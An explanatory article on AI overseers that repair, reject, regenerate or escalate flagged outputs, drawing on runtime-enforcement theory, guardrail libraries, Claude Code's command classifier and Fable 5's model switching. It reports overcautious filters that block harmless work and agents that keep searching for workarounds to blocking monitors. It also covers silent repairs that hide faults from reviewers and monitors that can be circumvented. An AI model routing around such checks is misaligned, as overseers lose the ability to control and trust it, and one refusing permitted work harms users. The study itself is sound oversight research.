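# Risks of AI oversight systems that repair outputs instead of rejecting them

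## What an overseer can do with a flagged output

An overseer is a program, model or person that inspects an AI system's output before it takes effect and decides what happens to it. The output may be code, a shell command, an answer to a question or a finished advertisement. The overseer flags any output it judges faulty or suspect, and the output counts as flagged even if that judgment is wrong. What the overseer does next is a separate design decision, which can go wrong in its own ways.

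One such overseer works inside Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model writes software and runs commands on the user's machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself a language model, that reads each risky command before it runs and either allows or blocks it. Other overseers follow written rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing these rules, each of which names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the overseer asks the user. The four general responses are to stop the action, ask the user to inspect it, have the model re-examine its own plan, or run another action that the rule's writer fixed in advance.

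In systems like these, an overseer can handle a flagged output in five ways. It can release the output and write a log entry. It can reject the output and release nothing in its place. It can regenerate the output by having a model produce a new one, usually after telling the model what was wrong. It can escalate the output to a person, who decides what to do. Or it can repair the output by changing it and releasing the changed version.

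### A function without a bounds check

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function in the language C that returns one element of an array, and the assistant writes this:

```c
int getValueFromArray(int *array, int len, int index) {
    return array[index];
}
```

Here `len` is the number of elements and `index` is the position the caller wants. In an array of ten, the positions run from 0 to 9, but C does not enforce these limits, so a call with index 10 or −1 makes the program read whatever lies next to the array in memory. The example adapts one in MITRE's *CWE-125*, the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of software faults. An attacker who exploits such a read may obtain cryptographic keys or personal data, or crash the program. A bounds check prevents this by comparing the index with the limits of the array before reading.

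The overseer notices that the check is missing and flags the function.

| Action | What the user gets | What the people in charge learn |
|---|---|---|
| Release with a log entry | The faulty function, at once | That a check was missing, if somebody opens the log |
| Rejection | No function | That the assistant failed at this request |
| Regeneration | A second draft, after another model call | How many drafts it took, if the overseer keeps count |
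| Escalation | Nothing until a person decides | The fault itself, while it still matters |
| Repair | The function with a check added | Whatever the overseer records, which may be nothing |

A log entry takes the least effort of these options and is the easiest to ignore. Even a warning attached to the output may change little. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had AI agents answer questions through web services that returned wrong counts without any error message. Seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of these runs with no overseer, and in 70.1% when they were shown a warning after a failed consistency check.

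Claude Code has the model regenerate a flagged output. When the classifier blocks a command, the model gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the model and turns to the user. Without a limit, the model might eventually produce a version that the overseer fails to flag. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), monitors that block generally stop only individual actions, and agents keep searching for workarounds at machine speed.

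Escalation gives the decision to someone who may know what the user wanted, but people tire of being asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own code, so an engineer guarding a live system may well do better.

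Repair and regeneration can look alike from outside, particularly when the overseer is a language model. They differ in who writes the released version and usually in how much of the original survives. A repairing overseer inserts one line into the function and leaves the rest alone. Some guardrail products, which filter a model's text, similarly blank out a phone number and pass on the rest. An assistant that rewrites the function from scratch may change something that was fine. People who supervise AI do both. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of novice software engineering students, the students edited the AI's output in 51.0% of classifiable interventions and changed the prompt in 28.2%.

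### The steps of a repair

A rejecting overseer has to detect the fault and should leave a record. A repairing overseer has more to get right.

1. Detect. The overseer has to notice the fault, and may miss it. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, took 90 pieces of AI-written code whose faults their own tool had proved with a mathematical solver. Six standard scanners together caught 2 of them. The faults were largely arithmetic overflows, so the figure need not carry over to bounds checks.

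2. Diagnose. The overseer looks for the root cause, the fault that produces the failure, as distinct from the place where the failure shows. Say a search routine returns −1 for "not found" and the caller passes that −1 on as an index. The program crashes inside the array function. Tools that catch the bad read at run time, as MITRE notes, report the error condition and not the original mistake. An overseer that guesses "index too large" will guard the wrong end of the array.

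3. Edit. The overseer changes the code and may damage something else in passing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), frontier models of early 2026 corrupted on average a quarter of a document's content by the end of long editing jobs. Inserting one condition is a far smaller task.

4. Check. The overseer tests the new version, and the tests may accept a bad one. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) describes an experiment on Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs, that deleted one statement at a time from each faulty program. For 59 bugs, 9.0% of the workable ones, a single deletion was enough to make the tests pass.

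5. Release. The repaired function has to replace the faulty one everywhere. If the editor displayed the first draft while the overseer was still working, the user may already have pasted it into another file.

6. Record. The overseer should keep the original, the edit and the reason for it. If the people who rely on or review the output never see the change, the result is a silent repair. Reviewers then see an assistant that never forgets a bounds check.

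7. Feed back into training. Developers may use the released outputs to train the next model. If the data contain only the repaired function, filed as the assistant's own work, the assistant gets credit for a line it did not write.

Errors in one step also affect later steps. An overseer that misdiagnoses the fault may write a test based on the same misdiagnosis, and its wrong edit will then pass that test.

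### Plausible and correct repairs

Checking a security fix often starts from a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers a known vulnerability. For the array function, a PoC could be a call that asks for element 10 of a ten-element array, run under a tool that halts the program at any bad memory access. The overseer inserts a condition:

```c
if (index < len) return array[index];
return -1;
```

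The proof of concept no longer triggers anything, and ordinary calls still return the right element, but a call with index −1 still reads memory before the array. MITRE's catalogue lists the same incomplete check as an example of bad code, next to the complete one, `index >= 0 && index < len`.

A repair is plausible if it passes the checks applied to it, and correct if it does what was intended on all relevant inputs, including those that no check covers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to sampling, since a finite set of tests covers only part of what a program is supposed to do. Researchers in program repair say that a fix overfits when it passes the available tests without correcting the fault in general.

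The oracle is whatever judges an output. It can be a test suite, a reference program or a human, and each can misjudge. If the PoC were the only oracle, a function that returned −1 for every index would pass. A reference program can also fail a sound repair because it behaves differently in a way the requirement allows. The gap between plausible and correct patches varies a good deal with the oracle. *BRIEF* (2026) tested one repair tool on Defects4J and counted 256 correct patches among 336 plausible ones, while *Vul4Py* (2026), which pairs an exploit test with the project's own tests, reports 98 of 104.

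More tests will not show what the user intended. CMU SEI's *ARR30-C. Do not form or use out-of-bounds pointers or array subscripts*, a rule from a widely used C coding standard, gives two fixes for the same check, which tests only the upper limit. One adds the lower limit, and the other declares the index as an unsigned type, which cannot hold a negative number. Both are correct if negative positions are meaningless, but wrong if the user wanted −1 to mean "the last element", as it does in Python. Returning −1 for a bad index is also a guess, since the array may contain a genuine −1.

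### Mistaken flags

A flag can be wrong. Every caller in the program may already check the index, which makes the function safe there. The overseer may also have run a test that fails at random, or run it on a broken build. *Decided or Open?* (2026) lists both among the reasons archives record correct patches as failures.

How often an overseer wrongly flags an output depends on how its designers tuned it. Anthropic's classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless commands in a sample of real use. The trade-off was that it missed 17% of 52 commands that had overstepped the user's wishes. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for AI-generated video ads. They set their product judge, a model that compares each scene with the catalogue photos, to miss as little as possible, and only about half its flags were right.

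Asking an overseer for a repair may produce more mistaken flags. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short programs, once for a verdict alone and once for a verdict with an explanation and a fix. On the most carefully checked labels, the share of correct programs that the models rejected rose from 3.7% to 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. Some of the unnecessary fixes did harm, with 17.5% of edits to programs labelled correct failing the tests or not running. However, counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had been labelled correct and had passed an earlier audit, so many of the flags that first looked mistaken were sound.

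The harm from a mistaken flag depends on which of the five actions follows. Releasing the output with a log entry loses nothing, while rejecting it discards a good function. Claude Code regenerates the output, which usually takes a single retry. Escalation takes a person's time. Reviewing one 15-second ad with the judges' findings on screen took a median of 4.1 minutes. A needless repair to the array function probably only adds a redundant condition, but it can also introduce a fault into working code.

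### The case for repair and the case for rejection

Repair gives the user the function they asked for, with no wait for a reviewer or a new draft. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the tests in 93.1% of reviews. Outright rejection can leave very little to use. In the ad pipeline, rejecting every ad with a wrong product in any scene would have thrown out 117 of 120 ads, even though redoing a scene can save an ad. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites results in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Users also turn off overseers that slow them down. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

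A withheld function cannot leak anything, and to reject it the overseer need not find the root cause or guess what the user meant. It only has to recognize correctly that something is wrong. Dip and colleagues cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% by withholding results that failed an exact check, mostly by answering instead that the count could not be determined. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking raised the rate of completed tasks, because the blocked action would have silently corrupted data that the rest of the task depended on. By contrast, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a repair can pass its tests and still remove a wanted feature or introduce a new vulnerability. A rejection also leaves a task undone, so somebody is likely to ask why, and the developers may learn that their assistant forgets bounds checks. They will learn this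 only if the overseer passes on its reason, because a rejection without an explanation looks much like an outage to the user.

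## What a monitor that edits can enforce and a monitor that stops cannot

Long before language models wrote code, computer scientists in the field of runtime enforcement compared monitors that stop a program with monitors that edit its behaviour. A monitor is a program that intercepts another program's actions before they take effect. The field's main results are theorems about sequences of actions, so they also apply to an AI agent's commands, as long as someone can state the rule as a test on such a sequence. This is easy for a rule like "never delete a file outside this folder", but not for "be helpful".

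### Monitors that can only stop

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) analysed monitors whose only response to a program about to break a rule is to terminate it. Schneider modelled them as security automata, which have a set of states and permitted moves between them. The monitor terminates the program at any action for which the current state has no move. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending a message after reading a file. Its automaton starts in the state "no file read", where the program may do anything. A read moves it to the state "file read", which has a move for every action except a send.

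A halting monitor has a record of what the program has done but no information about what it will do next. Suppose a run breaks the rule so far but would comply if the program closed a file it had opened. The program might stop before closing it, so the monitor has to terminate the run now, even though some of the runs it terminates would have complied. A halting monitor can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if no later action can make up for a violation. Such rules are called safety properties. "No send after a read" is an example, since nothing the program does later unsends the message. "Every customer who pays gets served" is not a safety property, and Schneider's monitor cannot enforce it because it can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking a payment but cannot make the seller deliver.

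### Monitors that drop and add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated the monitor as a device that transforms the stream of actions. They distinguished four kinds by what each may do to the stream:

- A truncation automaton releases each action or terminates the program, much like Schneider's monitor.
- A suppression automaton can also drop one action and let the program continue.
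- An insertion automaton can add actions of its own or terminate the program, but it cannot drop an action and carry on.
- An edit automaton can both drop and add, so it can replace one action with another.

When a monitor drops a command and lets the rest of the run through, it rejects the command but alters the run. Suppression therefore counts as repair if the output is the whole run, but not if it is the single command.

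### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues set two requirements for a monitor. Here, σ is the sequence of actions the program attempts, M(σ) is the sequence the monitor releases, and P is the rule.

- Soundness: M(σ) obeys P, for every σ.
- Transparency: if σ already obeys P, then M(σ) is equivalent to σ.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that releases nothing is sound for any rule that an empty run obeys. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives a less obvious example, in which a server must answer each request before it accepts the next. A monitor that drops every request keeps the server within the rule, but it also impairs a server that worked properly, and outsiders then see answers to requests that never appeared.

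"Equivalent" has two meanings here. Precise enforcement requires the monitor to release each action of a good run before it processes the next. Interactive programs usually need this because they can't continue until an action returns a value. Effective enforcement lets the monitor delay actions or release a different sequence with the same effect, such as closing a file once instead of twice.

### One rule under three monitors

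Take the rule that no message may leave after the program has read a secret file, and a program that attempts five actions.

| The program attempts | Halting monitor | Suppressing monitor | Inserting monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a greeting | Releases it | Releases it | Releases it |
| Read the secret file | Releases it | Releases it | Releases it |
| Send a report | Terminates the program | Drops it | Adds "close the secret file", then terminates the program |
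| Log "report sent" | Never reached | Releases it | Never reached |
| Close the secret file | Never reached | Releases it | Never reached |

All three monitors are sound, since none of them lets a message out after the read. They are also transparent, because a program that never sends after reading runs unchanged under each.

The halting monitor leaves the secret file open. The inserting monitor closes it but still cannot let the report be sent, because no action added before a forbidden send makes the send permissible. Insertion works better when the violation is a missing step. For the rule that a program may write only to a file it has opened, *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) describes a monitor that inserts the missing "open" and allows the write. The suppressing monitor lets the program finish, but it also releases a false log entry.

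An edit automaton could replace the report with a warning, but if the warning is sent as a message, it breaks the same rule. Schneider also considered notifying the program that the step was an error and letting it choose a different one, much as Claude Code does with a blocked command. The program could then log "report blocked". Schneider found that adding this response to a halting monitor does not change which rules it can enforce.

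### What editing adds

Under precise enforcement, editing usually adds nothing to that set either. Ligatti and colleagues proved that all four automata precisely enforce the safety properties and no others, provided the program may attempt any actions in any order. If a rule is not a safety property, some bad run could still turn good. If the monitor edits that run while it is bad, it also alters the good run that begins the same way, which breaks transparency. If it leaves the run alone and the program stops there, it breaks soundness.

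A monitor that edits can enforce some policies that a monitor that halts cannot, provided its designers know which runs of the program are possible. Suppose a program always acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it, and the operators want to allow only one use. A monitor that halts the program at the second use leaves the resource locked. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the program release the resource, while an insertion automaton can release the resource itself and then halt the program.

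The gain is much larger when the monitor may delay actions or substitute equivalent ones. Three examples from Ligatti and colleagues separate the automata.

In one example, a policy requires users to log in with authentication, and a plain login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. A suppression automaton can enforce this policy by dropping the plain login and waiting. If an authenticated login follows, the effect is the same as if both had gone through. An insertion automaton cannot enforce the policy, because it cannot drop the plain login, and an authenticated login that it added might duplicate one still to come.

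Passengers on a cable car must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. An insertion automaton adds "show ticket to the driver" whenever someone boards without having shown one. A suppression automaton cannot enforce this rule, because suppressing the boarding would keep out a passenger who was about to show a ticket. In the model, the insertion automaton also shows a ticket on behalf of a passenger who would never have shown one.

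In a market, anyone who takes apples must pay for the number they take, either before or after taking them. Only an edit automaton can enforce this rule. It holds back whichever action comes first until the other arrives, then releases both.

In general, an edit automaton can use the same trick of holding back every action until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releasing everything it held. If a run never recovers, the automaton releases only the longest opening stretch that obeyed the rule. A monitor built this way delays or withholds actions but never corrects them. Ligatti and colleagues used this construction to prove that edit automata can effectively enforce any property of finite runs that a computer can check.

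### What becomes of a bad run

Transparency applies only to runs that already obey the rule. When a run breaks the rule, the monitor only has to be sound, so it can produce any output the rule allows. In the secret-file example, a monitor could respond to the forbidden send by deleting the user's other files. It would still be sound and transparent, because the rule doesn't forbid deleting files.

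Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found this gap when they tried and failed to use the general theorem to show that the apple-market automaton drawn by Ligatti and colleagues enforces its rule. The drawn automaton and the one constructed in the proof produce equivalent outputs for shoppers who follow the rule, but different outputs once a shopper breaks it.

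| The shopper attempts | Expected from the description | Drawn automaton | Automaton from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1, take 1 | Pay 1, take 1 | Take 1, pay 1 | Pay 1, take 1 |
| Take 1, browse, pay 2, take 2 | Warn, browse, pay 2, take 2 | Warn, take 2, pay 2 | Nothing |
| Take 1, pay 2, take 2 | Pay 2, take 2 | Warn | Nothing |
| Pay 1, browse, pay 2, take 2, browse | Browse, pay 2, take 2, browse | Browse, warn | Nothing |

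The expected outputs come from Bielova and Massacci's reading of the English description, and they marked the last case as unclear. Neither automaton produces these outputs on the bad runs. The automaton from the proof releases nothing after an early mistake, no matter how many apples the shopper later pays for, because the run as a whole never becomes valid again.

If one doctor forgot to enter a research protocol number when dispensing a drug, a security automaton or an edit automaton would stop all requests by all doctors for all drugs. Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti (2009) pointed out that this would be intolerable in a hospital.

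### Attempts to constrain the edit

To remedy this, they defined good runs as repetitions of a smaller unit, such as one dispensation, so that a monitor can drop the unit that went wrong and keep the others. Bielova and Massacci (2011) developed this approach into a method of enforcement by suppression. They also proposed a criterion of predictability, which Aceto and colleagues summarize as the requirement that one should be able to predict how many changes a monitor will make to turn a bad run into a good one. Shields, which replace a learning agent's actions, follow a related principle and alter as few outputs as possible.

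Aceto and colleagues extend transparency to faulty programs by requiring the monitor to leave alone whatever such a program does that is not part of a violation. Khoury and Hallé reach a similar position after working out what monitors could enforce with more freedom to alter runs. They found that such monitors could enforce almost every rule, in some cases by releasing nothing, and concluded that the usual conditions give monitors "unusually broad licence to alter invalid sequences". They think a practical suppression monitor should remove only the actions that violate the rule.

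These constraints would rule out the deleted files and the paralysed hospital, but they do not determine which edit is right. The suppressing monitor in the secret-file example removed only the action that broke the rule, and still released a false log entry. A small edit can also be wrong because later actions depend on the action the monitor changed.

Several replacements often satisfy the rule. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023) observe that earlier work had not addressed how to choose the best one, and propose a monitor with separate parts for altering the run, checking it against the rule and selecting among the results. Somebody still has to supply the ranking that the selector uses.

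Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, notes that most approaches make the person who writes a rule also specify how to enforce it. AgentSpec works this way, with a response attached to each rule. Cassar regards this as a burden and instead derives the monitor automatically from a logical formula. But the requirement is useful because it makes the rule's writer decide what should follow a violation, such as asking the user. A monitor derived from the formula alone needs a default, and Cassar's drops the offending action.

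### Rules about what a program could do

Some rules concern what a program is able to do, which a single run may not reveal. Aceto and colleagues consider the rule that a program must be unable to accept a request or unable to send an answer. A program that has both abilities breaks this rule, while one that can only accept a request follows it. When a request comes in, a monitor cannot tell which of the two programs it is watching, because it sees only the current run, not what else the program could have done.

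A monitor that suppresses both actions makes the faulty program comply, but it also blocks the only action the correct program takes. Suppressing only answers would spare that program but break a different correct one, which can only answer. No suppression monitor is both sound and transparent for this rule, and Aceto and colleagues show that replacing actions does not help. Inserting actions would immediately alter correct programs. Information leaks raise a similar difficulty. Whether an output reveals a secret can depend on what the program would have output if the secret had been different, which is why Schneider held that monitors that only watch execution cannot enforce such rules.

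### Actions that a monitor cannot hold back or undo

The proof that edit automata can enforce any rule assumes that the monitor can delay every action. Khoury and Hallé quote a counterexample from later work by Ligatti's group. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and then decide not to send the email. It has to send or block the email before the rest of the run has happened. An overseer of an AI agent faces the same choice whenever the agent needs a response from outside before its next step.

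Insertion has limits too. A monitor that lacks a secret key cannot add an action that requires one. Even when no key is needed, the monitor must choose the contents of any action it adds or substitutes, as the overseer did when it invented −1 as the return value for a bad array index. Aceto and colleagues point out that a sensible default value is not always obvious.

Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions into four classes. A monitor can block or add a controllable action, such as opening a file. It can block but not add a suppressible action, and their example is sending an email. It can add but not block an insertable action, such as a delay before processing a request. It can only watch an observable action, such as the passage of time. Schneider used the passage of time to show that some safety properties are unenforceable. A monitor can terminate a program but cannot stop time, so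 it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined Schneider's theory to separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

Under this classification, a monitor can enforce "no send after a read" only if it can block every action that might violate the policy. This is hard because a program may have many ways to send a message, including some deep in the system, as Schneider warned. The designers have to find each one and include it in the definition of a send, whether the monitor halts the program or edits its actions.

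## How guardrail software rewrites model outputs

Guardrail products handle faulty passages in a model's text in several ways. Some replace the passage by a fixed rule or delete the field that failed a check. Others mask the risky words and have a model fill the gaps, tell a model what was wrong and ask for a new draft, or give the user another model's answer. Developers can also train the original model to give a safe partial answer, so the guardrail has less to correct.

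### The on-fail actions of Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI is a Python library in which a developer attaches checks, called validators, to a "guard" around the model. One validator detects toxic language, and another detects personal data. The developer sets an on-fail action for each validator, so the same guard can delete a swear word but raise an error over a phone number. If the developer sets no action, the library logs the failure and releases the text unchanged.

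Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* gives the result of each action for a model that has returned "damn you!".

| Action | What the calling program gets | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| NOOP | "damn you!" | Release with a log entry |
| EXCEPTION | An error instead of text | Rejection |
| REFRAIN | An empty response | Rejection |
| FILTER | An empty response, or, in structured data, the record without the failed field | Rejection of a text, repair of a record |
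| FIX | "you!" | Repair |
| REASK | A new draft from the model | Regeneration |
| FIX_REASK | "you!" if it passes a second check, otherwise a new draft | Repair, then regeneration if needed |

A developer can also write a custom function, and whatever it returns becomes the released text. None of the built-in actions passes the output to a person, so escalation requires custom code.

According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the library logs a validator's failure and then takes the specified action. FIX inserts a replacement that the validator supplies, though some validators supply none. REASK puts the validator's error message into a new prompt and can repeat this up to a limit the developer sets. In the "damn you!" example, the error message lists two banned words, one of which the model never used. FIX_REASK makes the same edit as FIX, runs the validator again, and asks for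 a new draft only if the edited text fails.

Only NOOP and EXCEPTION work with streaming, where the program displays text while the model is still generating it. An edit would come too late if the reader had already seen the original text.

### What the calling program sees

Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail Actions* applies a personal-data validator to the sentence "Hello, my name is John Doe and my email is john.doe@example.com". With the NOOP action, the output is the unchanged sentence, and `validation_passed` is False. With FIX, the output is `Hello, my name is <PERSON> and my email is <EMAIL_ADDRESS>`, and `validation_passed` is True.

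True is accurate for the released text, since the placeholders contain no personal data. But an output that never had a fault also gets True, so anyone who reads only this field can't tell that a repair happened. A developer can still find the leak, because the result also includes the model's raw text and the guard's history lists the failed validations.

The same page includes an example of a needless intervention. A user asks for a fake person and email address, and the validator flags the answer. After one REASK, the model returns `<PERSON>` and `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>` and invites the user to use them "for any creative purposes". The flag was mistaken because an invented name identifies nobody, and acting on it removed everything the user had asked for.

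Guardrails AI recommends FIX and REASK only for simple uses. For more complex uses, it advises developers to switch to exceptions, which let the calling program respond differently depending on which validator failed.

### How a small edit changes the meaning

Cutting "damn" from "damn you!" does little damage. The following invented examples show the same kinds of edit doing more.

| Edit | Before | After |
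|---|---|---|
| Replace names | John Doe accused Mary Roe of theft. | `<PERSON>` accused `<PERSON>` of theft. |
| Delete a banned word | I never called you an idiot. | I never called you an. |
| Delete a field | amount: 500, currency: yen | amount: 500 |
| Delete an unsupported sentence | Ibuprofen should help. Do not take it if you have a stomach ulcer. | Ibuprofen should help. |

Readers can see that something is missing from the first two results, but the payment record and the medical advice look complete. A program that assumes the amount is in dollars would pay far too much, and a patient with an ulcer would not see the warning about ibuprofen. Guardrails AI offers a validator that deletes sentences it estimates to be hallucinated, so it could delete the ibuprofen warning if the source document didn't contain it.

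When a model fills the gap, the edit is harder still to notice. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built LLaDA-Guard from a language model that learns by restoring masked words. It scores a text by how much better the label "unsafe" explains the words than the label "safe" does:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard flags any text with a positive score. It then masks each word or word fragment in turn and recomputes the score. The more the score drops, the more that word contributed to the flag. LLaDA-Guard masks the words that contributed most and fills the gaps with words that fit the label "safe". A second safety model, Qwen3Guard, rates the result, and the process repeats until the text passes or reaches the limit on edits.

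Lek and colleagues applied this to users' prompts, but an overseer could edit answers the same way. The prompt "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe". The new prompt is fluent and harmless, but anyone who typed the original would get an answer to a question they had not asked.

This rewrite would still count as a success, because the only test was whether Qwen3Guard rated the new prompt safe. At the largest budget, the method passed that test for 99% of flagged prompts in one collection, 55% in another and 17% in a third. (The paper gives the average as 60.7%, but these three figures average 57.0%.) In the third collection, about five in six prompts remained unsafe after editing, and an overseer would still have to reject them. LLaDA-Guard also wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless prompts in a set with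 alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", so an overseer that rewrote everything it flagged would alter those too.

### Rewriting until a score passes

RAIL Guard uses a grading program to score each model output from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy and transparency, and sends any output with an overall score below 7 for rewriting. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested the system on four commercial models in *RAIL Guard*, and 426 of 4,276 outputs scored below 7. They tried three remedies on all 426, with up to three attempts each, and had a language model rate the usefulness of the results from 1 to 5. The flagged outputs were rated 4.70 before the remedies.

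| Remedy | Reached the threshold | Usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| The same model rewrites with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| A separate safety-tuned model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Verma and colleagues present the difference between 96.9% and 49.1% as the advantage of repairing over blocking and retrying. However, the two conditions differ in which model does the writing as well as in the feedback. When the same model did the writing, feedback raised the success rate by only 11 percentage points. Most of the remaining gain and the loss of usefulness came with the separate model.

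The separate model's rewrites also differed more from the originals. Their average similarity score was 0.758 (1 is the closest match), against 0.872 when the model that wrote the text also rewrote it. This is one of the few published measurements of how much a guardrail's rewriting changes a text, but it is coarse because it compares numerical summaries of the two texts, which can be nearly identical even when one text is missing a "not".

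The grading program determines both which outputs need repair and whether the repair worked, so a rewrite that meets the program's criteria counts as a success even if it doesn't improve the output. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the program may be biased and that people have not yet checked its scores. Many of the flags also had little to do with danger. Only 0.9% of all outputs failed on safety, so fewer than one in ten of the flagged outputs can have failed for that reason. A rewrite that makes an answer a fifth less useful is hard to justify if the answer's main fault was citing no sources.

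Rewriting with feedback lowered the quality of 21 outputs, about 5% of all those the same model tried to repair. These 21 were among the 169 outputs that it failed to bring up to the threshold.

Verma and colleagues also tested RAIL Guard on agents that call tools, such as a program for changing file permissions. Without a guardrail, 10.6% of runs included an unsafe call. Checking each call before it ran cut this to 7.7%. Also letting the agent revise its blocked plan cut it to 7.1%, but this further drop was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 31 revised plans replaced one unsafe call with another.

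### Choosing by the type of fault

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models, offers "Automated Reasoning checks" that compare an answer with rules a company has written. This lets them distinguish between kinds of fault, whereas a single threshold treats every kind alike. The checks translate the text into premises and claims. In an example from AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, an employee asks about parental leave after two years of full-time work. The premises are full-time status and 24 months of service, and the claim is that the employee is eligible.

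The checks only report what they find. The company's own application has to act on it, and AWS recommends a different response to each finding:

- If the answer contradicts the rules, the application sends it back to a model together with the rules it broke.
- If the answer is right only under certain conditions, the model adds the missing conditions, or the application asks the user which of them apply.
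- If the question is ambiguous or contradicts itself, the application asks the user to clarify.

The questions matter because the answers provide information that no rewrite could supply. If the employee had not mentioned working full time, a model could only have guessed or hedged.

AWS advises limiting rewriting to two to five rounds. After that, the application can either return a standard message or release the best version so far with a warning. The second option gives the user an answer that has failed its check. In the experiment with faulty web services described earlier, a warning barely reduced the number of wrong answers.

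A result of "valid" covers only the claims that the checks could translate. If the answer about parental leave also promises that the employee's job will be waiting, and the company's rules don't mention this, the eligibility claim can pass while the promise remains unverified. A rewrite could therefore pass because the error has moved into a sentence that the checks cannot translate. On some of Bedrock's interfaces, the checks also don't run if the developer forgets to tag the text. The request still succeeds without an error, and the only sign of the problem is a usage count of zero. AWS recommends logging the original answer, the rewriting prompt, the new version and the result for every round.

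*Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about academic policy at the University of South Carolina. A guardrail checks each draft answer for course recommendations, speculation and personal data. In one passage, the guardrail corrects minor violations and rejects drafts with major ones, but in another it replaces any violating draft with a standard refusal.

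The paper does not define "minor" or "major", and the boundary is not obvious. For example, an accurate summary of the degree requirements might end "so you should take statistics first". Deleting the recommendation would leave a useful answer, while a refusal would withhold it. But if the whole summary had been written to support the recommendation, the remaining text would still convey the advice, less visibly. Torkian and Zhou tested the refusals and found that the assistant correctly refused 12 of 14 unsafe queries and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. They did not measure the corrections, although the system's logs of every intermediate output contain the data needed to do so.

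Carolina Guide rewrites questions more safely. When it rejects a question as out of scope, it looks for related policies and offers reworded questions that the student can click. The student sees the new wording and can ignore it if it doesn't match what they meant, which the person who asked about the end of the world had no chance to do.

### Answers from a different model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a rival model. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. This resembles regeneration, except that a different model writes the new answer, and Anthropic chose that model because it is less capable in these fields.

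Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better for users than a refusal. It set the classifiers to err on the side of caution and reported that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, including those where the request was harmless. Anthropic admits that needless switches to Opus are a drawback, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a classifier added at the end of June flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

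Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how the apps show users the switch, with a notice in the conversation and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can reword the message or send it to a weaker model. The classifiers also scan files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch.

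How much harm remains depends on what the weaker model can do. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks in Anthropic's launch tests, but those tests ran in a mode that blocks requests without passing them to another model. In ordinary use, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5's performance on cybersecurity tasks is close to that model's.

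When Fable 5 refuses a request made through its API, the developer by default receives the refusal with a reason. Anthropic documents that this refusal arrives as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will treat it as a normal answer. Developers can opt in to automatic switching to a weaker model, and the response then marks where the switch happened. Anthropic notes that later turns in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model without a marker, so a program that counts markers will miss those substituted answers.

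Anthropic initially hid one safeguard from users. When someone asked for help building frontier AI models, Fable 5 still answered, but with its abilities deliberately reduced. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* quotes the original system card, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". According to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal state as it wrote, and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

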